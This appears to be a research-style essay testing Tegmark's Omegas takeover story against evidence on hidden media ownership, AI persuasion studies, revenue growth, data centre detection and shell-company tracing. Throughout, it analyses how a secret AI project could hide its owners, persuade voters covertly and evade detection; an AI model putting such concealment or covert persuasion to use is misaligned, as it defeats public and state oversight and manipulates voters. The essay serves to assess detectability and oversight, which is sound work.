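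These laws mostly help people who can report a crime or a serious danger. An animator at a front company who worked out that an AI was drawing all the cartoons might have neither to report, because hiding a company's owner from the public is often legal, and so is using a better AI than anyone knows about. If the animator told a newspaper, the company could sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement. The stand-ins and accountants would be more able to report a crime, since they would know about any false statements to banks and government agencies, but they might have signed some of those statements themselves.

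## Could a hidden owner of news media change public opinion?

The Omegas use their news channels first to win people's trust and only later to persuade them. In the version that Nautilus reprints, the channels pay reporters well and expose local scandals. In divided countries, the team runs one channel for each political camp, and the channels appear to have different owners. Where governments censor the news, the team complies, with the internal slogan "The truth, nothing but the truth, but maybe not the whole truth". Once viewers trust them, the channels begin to show touching stories about old enemies and documentaries about nuclear winter. Free online courses also persuade people gradually, with each video making viewers more willing to accept the next.

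For this to work, an owner has to be able to change what a newsroom covers, the coverage has to change how people vote, and viewers mustn't find out who owns the channels.

### What a new owner changes

In September 2017 Sinclair Broadcast Group, which owns local television stations across the United States, bought 14 stations from Bonten, ten of which produced their own news. The political scientists Martin and McCrain compared these ten with their competitors in the same markets, using transcripts from 743 stations. A hurricane or a local scandal would affect every station in a market, so if only the Sinclair stations changed their coverage, the new owner was probably responsible.

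Within four months, the new Sinclair stations were giving national politics about three percentage points more of their airtime, an increase of roughly a quarter over the usual amount. Most of that time came from coverage of local politics. The stations' language also moved to the right, judging by how often they used phrases typical of Republicans or Democrats in Congress. The shift was about one standard deviation, a measure of how much stations normally differ.

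*Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and Ornaghi, 2026) compared Sinclair with two other large groups, Nexstar and Gray. Coverage of local events fell by about 10 percent after Sinclair bought a station, rose by a similar amount after Nexstar did, and didn't clearly change after Gray did. All three companies sell advertising in the same kind of market, so the difference seems to come from the owners rather than the economics of owning many stations.

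Viewers hardly reacted to any of this. Sinclair's stations lost no measurable audience, and Nexstar's gained only a little. This casts doubt on the Omegas' first phase, which assumes that better news quickly attracts viewers. But it makes the second phase easier, because the same indifference keeps people watching when the slant changes. A hidden owner in a hurry would do better to buy a channel that people already watch than to start one, as the Omegas do where they can.

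Martin and colleagues also tested political knowledge and found no detectable change in whether people could identify their representative in Congress. One company has usually controlled only one of the main stations in each market, so most residents were watching something else.

### Fox News and votes

Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News, a conservative cable channel, in October 1996. Cable companies in neighbouring towns added it in different years, often for reasons unrelated to local politics. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, used these differences in timing to compare 9,256 towns. Between the presidential elections of 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had Fox News than in towns that didn't. Voting trends in the two groups had been similar before the channel existed. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated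 that Fox News shifted about 200,000 votes nationally in the 2000 election, which George W. Bush won by carrying Florida by 537 votes.

Their data on which towns had the channel turned out to be poor. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40 percent of the places counted as having no Fox News on cable actually had it. With better data, the estimate falls to between 0.26 and 0.36 points.

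Martin and Yurukoglu also used a different method, based on cable channel numbers. People watch a channel more if its number is low, and in the 1990s these numbers depended largely on when each channel happened to reach a deal with each cable company. A lower number for Fox News led to about 2.5 more minutes of viewing a week, which raised the Republican vote by 0.3 percentage points among people who watched more because of the lower number.

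They then built a model of how viewers choose channels and how the channels change their views. In the model, removing Fox News from cable would have reduced the Republican vote share by 0.46 percentage points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008, as the channel's audience grew and its slant became stronger. The 2008 figure is hard to believe. Barack Obama won that year by about 7 points, so if the estimate were right, he would have won by about 20 without Fox News, a bigger margin than Ronald Reagan's in the 1984 landslide. The estimate for 2000 is more reliable because two different methods produce similar results.

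Fox News had this effect even though everyone knew who owned it and its slant was well known by 2000. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that the effect was no smaller in 2004. Viewers apparently don't allow enough for a bias they know about, so hiding the owner of a single channel may gain less than the Omegas think. Hiding the owner matters much more if the same owner runs channels for both sides, since each audience would feel betrayed if it found out.

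### Why the effects don't simply add up

If one channel moves the vote by half a point, an owner of twenty would not necessarily move it by ten. Martin and Yurukoglu used their model to estimate how far each news channel could swing an election if its owner cared only about votes, not profit. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest Republican vote share the owner could produce.

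| Election | CNN | Fox News | MSNBC | The three added up | One owner of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| 2004 | 14.6 | 9.6 | 4.1 | 28.2 | 21.2 |
| 2008 | 18.6 | 15.7 | 5.6 | 39.9 | 28.9 |

These estimates are worst cases from the same model that gives the doubtful figure for 2008, so their pattern matters more than their sizes. A single owner of all three channels has more power than any one channel, but less than the three channels' separate powers added together. One likely reason is that many people watch more than one channel, and each person can change their vote only once. DellaVigna and Kaplan found a similar limit in the towns they studied. Fox News had less effect where viewers had more channels to choose from.

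An owner can also push too hard. By 2008, according to Martin and Yurukoglu, Fox News was slightly further right than the position that would have won the Republicans the most votes, because a more extreme channel drives away people it could still persuade. The Omegas can afford to lose money on news, but they can't persuade people who have stopped watching. Their gentle push towards the centre makes sense for this reason, though it would work slowly, since a channel made to please one camp mostly tells its viewers what they already think.

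The opposite error is also a risk, because all these estimates come from a country where rival channels contradicted each other every night, and nobody has measured what happens when they stop. Suppressing a story also works differently from changing votes. If an owner controls nine newspapers out of ten, the tenth can still expose a scandal, so buying the tenth may matter more than buying the other nine. A secret project would gain most from suppressing the story of who owns the newspapers. Even if it owned all ten, it would still have to keep foreign media and social media users from reporting that story.

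The economists Kennedy and Prat studied media power in 36 countries. According to Columbia Business School's *Who Controls Votes*, every country had at least one news organisation with 8 percent or more of people's attention. If a quarter of voters believe whatever they hear, such an organisation could move about 1 percent of votes from one side to the other. That could decide a close election, but in the story the Omegas' parties win landslides in country after country. The same voters also have new jobs, better schools and cheaper energy from Omega companies, so the news isn't the only influence on how they vote.

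### What AI adds

A chatbot can answer a reader's particular objection, which a newspaper can't. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this on 76,977 people in Britain, across 707 political issues. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. A typical conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the AI's side. With the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the estimate was 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed. After a month, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

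A news owner mostly publishes things for people to read or watch. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a 200-word message by GPT-4o. A conversation was 2.9 points, or 41 percent, more persuasive than the message, which implies that the message alone moved people by about 7 points. This is far more than anyone has found for Fox News in 2000, but people in the experiment answered a question minutes after reading one argument. The Fox News estimates measure how people voted for president after months of hearing the other side as well.

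It isn't clear that a secret project's better AI would make it much more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that using ten times as much computing power in training made a model only about 1.6 points more persuasive, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Special training mattered more. When they trained a second model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive, a small, freely available model using its predictions did as well as a version of GPT-4o. A project might find better training methods and keep them secret, but a political party with a modest budget could already use this method.

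AI seems able to exceed human skill at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than human experts in written conversations. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour as well as opinions, for instance on whether people supported a petition.

The more persuasive models were also less accurate. In the most persuasive set-up, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation and 30 percent of them were wrong, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16 percent across the whole study. With a 30 percent error rate, a channel could quickly lose the trust it had worked hard to earn. But the errors don't seem to be what persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make facts up, it told more falsehoods and was no more persuasive.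 Offering many facts did help, so an AI that checked its facts could perhaps persuade just as well by choosing which true ones to mention, the method described in the Omegas' slogan.

People are harder to persuade about candidates than about policies. Before the 2024 American election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 people talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*). *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale after about six minutes, about four times the effect of an average political advertisement in earlier elections. Many participants still felt persuaded a month later, according to Scientific American. PsyPost reports that support among sceptics rose by nearly 15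 points in a similar test on whether Massachusetts should legalise psychedelic drugs, an issue on which few people had made up their minds.

The comparison with advertising may overstate how persuasive AI is. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) tested a chatbot and campaign videos in the same experiment, on three policy issues, and found the chatbot no more persuasive than a video of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot used an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models might be more persuasive than the videos, but testing both in one experiment is fairer than comparing results from different studies and years.

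### Persuasion that nobody announces

People in most of these experiments agreed to discuss politics with an AI, and those in Lin and colleagues' study knew it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). A hidden owner would want to persuade people without their knowing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closest to testing this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot much like the commercial ones and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly told some people's chatbots to argue against their users' views on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

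Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point in a referendum. The one-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A single open argument with a chatbot moved other participants' views by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The hidden version had few chances to persuade users. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never saw the topic mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news to the home page. Among those who saw an argument, the effect was only about 0.07 standard deviations. Although users didn't know about the instruction, they also became slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it.

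A news channel could cover basic income every evening without seeming odd, because people turn to it for politics. But it can't respond to a viewer's objections, and anyone can record its coverage and compare its slant with that of other channels. Velez and colleagues make a similar point about chatbots, which outsiders could test by asking the same questions repeatedly. An instruction can't change many people's minds without affecting what many people see, so outsiders have a chance to detect it.

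If people do notice the bias, the owner loses influence as well as customers. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. Fox News shows that a known bias needn't ruin a channel if its viewers like that bias, but a channel that has promised to be neutral has more to lose.

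### The CIA's radio station and magazines

Covertly funded media have reached large audiences for years. Radio Free Europe began broadcasting to communist Eastern Europe in 1950. It presented itself as the work of private American citizens, and a national campaign collected donations for it, but most of the money came from the CIA. American news organisations reported the connection in 1967, and Senator Clifford Case confirmed it publicly in January 1971, after millions of people had listened. The communist governments had said all along that American intelligence was behind the station, but their citizens had little reason to believe them.

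The CIA also funded the Congress for Cultural Freedom, which it helped to set up in West Berlin in 1950 to win over intellectuals who sympathised with the Soviet Union. The Congress had offices in dozens of countries and supported more than twenty magazines. The best known was *Encounter*, in London, which sold tens of thousands of copies. The CIA sent the money through charitable foundations, some of which did little besides pass it on.

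Those foundations helped expose the CIA's funding. In 1964 Congressman Wright Patman, who was investigating tax-exempt charities, named several that passed on CIA money, so reporters could look for other groups those charities had paid. The New York Times linked the CIA to the Congress for Cultural Freedom and *Encounter* in April 1966. Past and present editors wrote to the paper to say they knew of no such support. A year later Thomas Braden, who had run the CIA division in charge, wrote in a magazine article that the agency had placed one agent in the Congress and another as an editor of *Encounter*. The poet Stephen Spender, one of *Encounter*'s founding editors, resigned and said he had been misled.

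The funding stayed hidden for about 16 years at the Congress for Cultural Freedom and 17 at Radio Free Europe, counting to the first major press reports. Both organizations survived exposure. The U.S. Congress began to fund the radio station openly, and it outlived the Soviet Union. *Encounter* lasted until about 1990, but the Congress for Cultural Freedom changed its name and never recovered its standing.

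The CIA seldom had to tell the magazines it funded what to print. It mostly chose people who already agreed with it about communism and gave them money and an audience. An AI project could do the same, and its editors could truthfully say that nobody gave them orders. However, nobody knows how many people changed their opinions because of the magazines, and the respect of intellectuals would not be enough for a project that wanted to win elections.

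### Two operations from 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had closed accounts belonging to a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The Russian campaign had set up a research centre in Latin America as a front, and its local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The campaign also used ChatGPT to forge documents that looked like leaks. Some of its stories spread widely enough that officials had to deny them.

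The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 of their articles into about a dozen outlets, counting reprints. It also posted comments on social media, but few people seem to have noticed them. We don't know how many people read the articles, but placing them in outlets that already had readers evidently worked better than posting comments.

Neither campaign's audience was close to the size of the Omegas', but both show that a front with unwitting staff and invented reporters can already circulate material at little cost. OpenAI could catch them because they used its product, but no outside company would be able to monitor how a project used its own AI.

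### Who has to say what they own

The European Union has the broadest disclosure rules. Under the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied almost in full since August 2025, news outlets must publish the names of their beneficial owners and of any direct or indirect owner whose stake lets them influence important decisions. They must also publish how much public advertising money they receive. Each member state must keep a database of media owners and check whether large media mergers threaten the variety of news. The broadcaster in the earlier example of one owner and three purchases would have to name an owner on its own website as well as in a register, but that name could still be a stand-in's.

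American rules on media ownership depend on the technology. Television and radio stations file public ownership reports every two years, and a buyer needs approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before taking control of one. Martin and colleagues also describe an FCC limit that stops one company's stations from reaching more than 39 percent of the national television audience. Newspapers and magazines that use a special postal rate must print the names of their main owners once a year. No similar general rule covers news websites, podcasts or streaming channels. The Omegas could therefore run their free online channels in the United States without telling viewers who owned them, and would need stand-ins mainly when buying traditional stations.

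## Would fast growth give the project away?

A stand-in can hide who owns a company, but not how much it sells, how much electricity it uses or how many chips it buys. How much outsiders would notice depends on how large the project has to become and how quickly.

### How large the project would have to be

Christiano estimated in 2014 that a small team would need to become 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the world. If a team that spends $1 billion a year produces about $1 billion worth of goods and research, that increase would raise its annual output to about $10 trillion. This was about an eighth of world output in 2014 and is about a twelfth today.

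The team could also pick a smaller target, as a commenter under Grace's summary suggested. The table shows how much this helps a team that spends $1 billion a year. The world figures are approximate.

| What the team has to match | Yearly spending or output | Rise in productivity needed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole world economy | $120 trillion | 120,000-fold |
| The world's research and development | $3 trillion | 3,000-fold |
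| The world's armed forces | $2.7 trillion | 2,700-fold |
| What Anthropic has committed to pay, mostly for computing, over the next year | $71 billion | 71-fold |

A 71-fold rise is much easier to imagine than a 120,000-fold one. But money is a poor measure of some of these targets. Christiano pointed out that war needs large investments in people and equipment, so a team with as much money as the world spends on its militaries would still have no army.

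Another commenter mentioned Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others replied that European diseases helped enormously and many local people fought on the Spanish side. A small group can apparently win without outproducing anyone if it gets others to fight for it, but the Aztecs were aware of the Spanish.

The first commenter also suggested theft. A project that stole faster than the world economy grew would end up with most of the new wealth. If the economy grows by 3 percent a year, the project would have to steal more than $3.6 trillion a year, which seems hard to hide.

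Christiano himself suggested a way for a small group to win without growing much first. If AI research suddenly went from a small part of the economy to the most valuable part, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent. Today, 0.01 percent of world output is about $12 billion a year, which a few fronts could plausibly earn. This works only if the change surprises almost everyone, because otherwise others would buy the important resources first. He didn't think it very likely in 2014, and it looks less likely now that AI companies are spending enormous sums on chips. A hidden project could still benefit if it knew that something other than chips was about to become valuable.

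### How fast companies grow

The Omegas' film company goes from $10 million a day to $100 million a day in two months, so its revenue doubles about every 18 days. This is consistent with the story's claim that the company overtakes Netflix two months after launch, halfway through that rise. It would then be earning about $32 million a day, almost exactly what Netflix earned in 2017.

Anthropic is the obvious real-world comparison. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* calls it the fastest-growing company in the history of American business. Its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $9 billion a year later and $30 billion in April 2026. The doubling time therefore fell from nearly four months to about two.

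Growth has slowed since then. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) reports that the run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July, which implies a doubling time of about three months. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) gives $81 billion for the end of October. At the pace from July to October, revenue would take more than nine months to double.

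These figures are sensitive to a single good month. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds twelve months of subscriptions. About $10 billion of the latest rise came in October alone. Anthropic recorded $17 billion of revenue between July and September, a rate of about $68 billion a year. Ehsan also notes that the company warns in its filing of slower growth, possibly much slower.

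At $81 billion a year, Anthropic earns about $222 million a day, more than twice what the Omegas' film company earned after three months. But the Omegas went from $10 million to $100 million a day in two months, which took Anthropic about nine months if it grew steadily between the published figures.

To reach Christiano's $10 trillion, the film company would have to grow 274-fold from $36.5 billion a year, which is about eight doublings. How long this takes depends heavily on the growth rate.

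| Time to double | Example | Time from $36.5 billion to $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days | The Omegas' film company | 5 months |
| 2 months | Anthropic in early 2026 | 16 months |
| Nearly 4 months | Anthropic in 2025 | 2 years and 7 months |
| More than 9 months | Anthropic from August to October 2026 | More than 6 years |
| 1 year | A very successful ordinary company | 8 years |

The first few doublings would probably look like ordinary business success, but the last few would be very hard to explain, because the project would have outgrown every company in the world long before then. Amazon and Walmart each took in roughly $700 billion in 2025, a level the film company would reach after a little over four doublings. The project could divide its business among fronts, but to reach $10 trillion with firms that each sell $1 billion a year, it would need 10,000 of them. It would also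 need people to stand in as their owners, any of whom might talk.

A project might not need to sell so much, though. The commenter who proposed smaller targets observed that work counts as economic output only if somebody trades it. A person who became 10,000 times better at building houses, but built only their own, would add nothing to the local economy. A secret project could become far more capable while selling very little if its AI spent most of its time on research. Outsiders could then learn almost nothing from its sales, but they might still notice the electricity and space its computers needed.

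### Chips, electricity and buildings

Leading AI developers now pay more for computing than most companies earn. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and supporting infrastructure. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year from October 2026. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that short-term computing costs alone turned the company's second-quarter profit into a third-quarter loss.

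Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that an AI data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of power for its computers. Chips and networks account for $26 billion of this, and land, buildings and electrical works for the rest. The largest site Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capacity of 1,037 megawatts, so at that price it would have cost about $39 billion.

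A hidden trading fund that earned $400 million a year could build only about 10 megawatts of data centre capacity a year. That is enough to run the equivalent of roughly 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, or about 1 percent of the computing power at the largest site. The Omegas' film company could build nearly a gigawatt a year if it spent all its revenue on data centres.

Epoch AI's researchers find data centres through news reports, company announcements, social media and satellite images. After the New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, they searched pictures of Madison County and saw a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it looked like an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. While looking for one of Meta's data centres in Ohio, they accidentally found others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

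Unlike a warehouse, an AI data centre has a lot of cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. The researchers count the cooling units and their fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so they can then estimate how much power the computers draw. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit. In other cases where they could check, their estimates of the computers' power demand were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference figure.

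Permit applications provide more detail. A data centre's diesel generators pollute the air, so it normally needs an air quality permit. The application may include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the name of the facility's owner, though the named owner can be a shell company.

According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI's map covered about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power in November 2025. By 3 December 2026 it covered 46 percent, though the true figure could be as low as 30 percent or as high as 79. The researchers concentrate on large sites and on the United States, so the computing power missing from the map isn't necessarily secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions that the company SemiAnalysis sells similar information to businesses,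 so the project's competitors could buy it.

Epoch AI expects to miss many data centres below 100 megawatts. A 100-megawatt data centre would cost $3.8 billion at the usual price, far more than most of a hidden AI's income sources could pay for. Sable's 2,000 stolen chips would need only about 2 megawatts if they were similar to H100s. Galvanic's 200,000 chips would need about 200 megawatts, so its site would be much easier to find. A project that relies on computing power therefore becomes easier to spot as it grows, unless it finds a way to do far more with each chip.

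By using solar power, the Omegas would reveal less to the electricity company but make their sites easier to see from above. Solar panels produce about a quarter of their maximum output on average, so a steady 100 megawatts would take about 400 megawatts of panels, which might cover 2,000 acres or more.

Renting computers leaves different evidence. In the version Nautilus reprints, the Omegas build their own data centres partly because they fear that very large cloud bills would attract suspicion. A cloud provider knows how much each customer pays, but doesn't necessarily know what the customer is computing. Staff are probably less likely to expose the project. A data centre needs many builders but few people to run it, and Google promised only 40 jobs in return for tax breaks on a $500 million site in Texas.

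### Data centres under other names

That site was in Midlothian, near Dallas, and its developer called itself Sharka. According to the Washington Post's *Google reaped millions in tax breaks as it secretly expanded* (2019), Google's representatives first approached the city in 2016 under a code name. They asked officials to sign a secrecy agreement before telling them who the developer was, and told them the name about a year later. The public heard of Sharka in May 2018, when officials approved the tax breaks, and learned that it was Google two months later, about two years after the first approach.

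A campaign group requested records from places with data centres and got answers from six. Google had used shell companies in five of them. In Lenoir, North Carolina, officials agreed to treat the site's energy and water use as trade secrets. Google said competitors could use such figures to draw conclusions about its technology. Google, which is well placed to judge, thus thinks physical traces can reveal quite a lot.

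Meta did much the same in Beaver Dam, a Wisconsin city of 16,000 people. Wisconsin Watch's *At least 4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals for billion-dollar data centers* reports that the city's development corporation signed an agreement in December 2023 with an unknown company called Balloonist LLC. The agreement barred the corporation from revealing even that the project existed. The city council then voted 12–0 for a deal with a second shell company, and neither the agenda nor the minutes mentioned a data centre. A news report identified Meta as the likely developer in April 2025, 16 months after the agreement was signed, and Meta confirmed it eight months later.

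These arrangements are common. Wisconsin Watch reports that 25 of 31 data centre projects in Virginia had secrecy agreements. In Louisiana, Type Investigations (2026) reports that even a state legislator who represents the parish where Amazon is building didn't know about the project until it was announced. Officials there may not even disclose the company's name. Unlike the staff of Crypto AG, many of the people keeping these secrets knew they were doing so. They stayed quiet because they wanted the investment and had signed a contract.

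A fast-growing company gains far more from sixteen months of secrecy than a slow-growing one. In that time, a company that doubled every year would grow about two and a half times, and one that grew like Anthropic in 2025 would grow about 18 times. A company that doubled every two months would grow 256 times, almost enough to take the film company to $10 trillion. The Omegas' company would get there in a third of the time.

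The big companies may be giving up some of this secrecy because it angers residents. In October 2026, *Hyperscalers allow more scrutiny of controversial data center plans* (Cooter, 2026) reported that Google and Meta had said they would be more open, as Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business had earlier. If they keep their word, an anonymous developer will look more unusual.

### Whether other countries would find it and stop it

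Governments have spies and better satellites, and can demand records that researchers can't see. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states would use these advantages to stop a rival state's aggressive bid to dominate the world with AI, sabotaging its project with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

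States that discovered a dangerous project have often let it continue or copied it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided not to, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project from spies, and one of its physicists noticed in 1942 that American papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing in journals. The Soviet government responded by stealing the designs and building its own bomb. A state that discovered a secret AI project might similarly prefer to copy it.

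Sabotage also requires a state to know what it is attacking. The Omegas' data centres look like commercial cloud facilities, and even the staff believe that is what they are. A foreign government that bombed one on suspicion would risk a war and might destroy a real cloud business. It would also have to decide how much progress justifies an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves classify both monitoring rival projects and setting a threshold for retaliation as "wicked" problems, which have no clear test of success.

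Threats of sabotage are mainly meant to deter, and they work best against a government that knows its rivals are watching. A private group has little reason to hold back if it believes nobody has noticed it. If another country did find the group, it might not know whether to threaten the group or the host government, and it might wrongly assume that the host government was in charge of the project.

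### What would connect the firms

In Tegmark's story, the public sees the boom but doesn't know that the companies share an owner. Researchers who map data centres have much the same problem. They can often tell how much power a site uses but not who rents the computers, because cloud companies and AI developers keep many rental deals secret.

Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* shows how outsiders can sometimes identify a company's owner. Residents of Piqua, Ohio, knew the developer of a planned data centre only as J5 LLC. A filing by its Nevada branch gave an address at Meta's headquarters in California, and the manager it listed had been a senior lawyer at Facebook.

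The evidence linking a second Ohio developer, DB Stu LLC, to Meta is less direct. The woman who set it up works for a firm that registers companies for clients, and she also signed documents for several confirmed Meta companies. DB Stu was founded on the same day as Balloonist, the company from Beaver Dam. Its filings name an intermediary that appears in the papers of other Meta data centre companies, and its secrecy agreement with local officials is almost identical to J5's.

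None of these clues proves much alone. The same woman appears as an officer of 78 companies in one database, and Hunterbrook could connect only six of them to data centres. Delaware registers about a thousand new companies every working day, so two can easily share a registration date by chance. Unrelated companies are much less likely to share a date, a signatory, an intermediary and contract wording. Meta didn't respond to Hunterbrook's questions, so the case against it remains strong but unconfirmed.

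Quartz (2026) describes a similar link in Arkansas, where the same man managed two companies that later turned out to be fronts for Google. A secret project's fronts might also share managers, lawyers and addresses, because reusing them is cheaper and easier. If an AI did most of the paperwork, the project would have less reason to reuse people and documents.

Suppliers may be harder to do without. Solaris, a listed company that rents out power equipment, disclosed a ten-year contract for 500 megawatts with an unknown company, Hatchbo LLC. Hunterbrook Media found that the woman behind DB Stu's paperwork had also signed for Hatchbo, but couldn't establish who owns Hatchbo. The contract was too big for Solaris to keep from its shareholders, so the public knows that somebody is planning an enormous data centre but doesn't know who it is.

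Somebody also has to be interested enough to investigate. People in Piqua were worried about their water, electricity bills and noise, and more than 2,500 people had signed a petition. A front company that made cartoons or batteries wouldn't bother its neighbours in this way. A secret project's data centres would therefore probably attract investigators before its film studio did. Those investigators would be looking for a technology company that wanted to avoid a planning dispute.

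### Why a giant could hide more

An existing technology giant could hide a new source of income among its other sales. Ehsan reports that the revenue of Amazon's cloud business rose 39 percent year over year to $45.98 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that Amazon doesn't say how much of this came from Anthropic. The increase comes to about $140 million a day. All the revenue of the Omegas' film company could fit within that increase, and outsiders would see only strong quarterly growth.

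The giant's physical traces would be less suspicious too. People expect Amazon or Google to buy chips and build data centres, so another 100 megawatts would hardly need an explanation. Researchers could find the building, measure its power use and identify its owner, and still not know that a secret AI was running there. Such a company wouldn't need shell companies to hide its ownership of the computers, though it might still use shells to buy other things, such as a newspaper.

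A giant company also has far more people who might discover the project. Its finance staff have to record where the money comes from, its auditors can ask about it, and its engineers may wonder why they can't use so many of the company's chips. A small, new company has fewer people to keep quiet, but it has no older business in which to hide $100 million a day. Its bank and tax office would see nearly all of that money arrive within its first few months.
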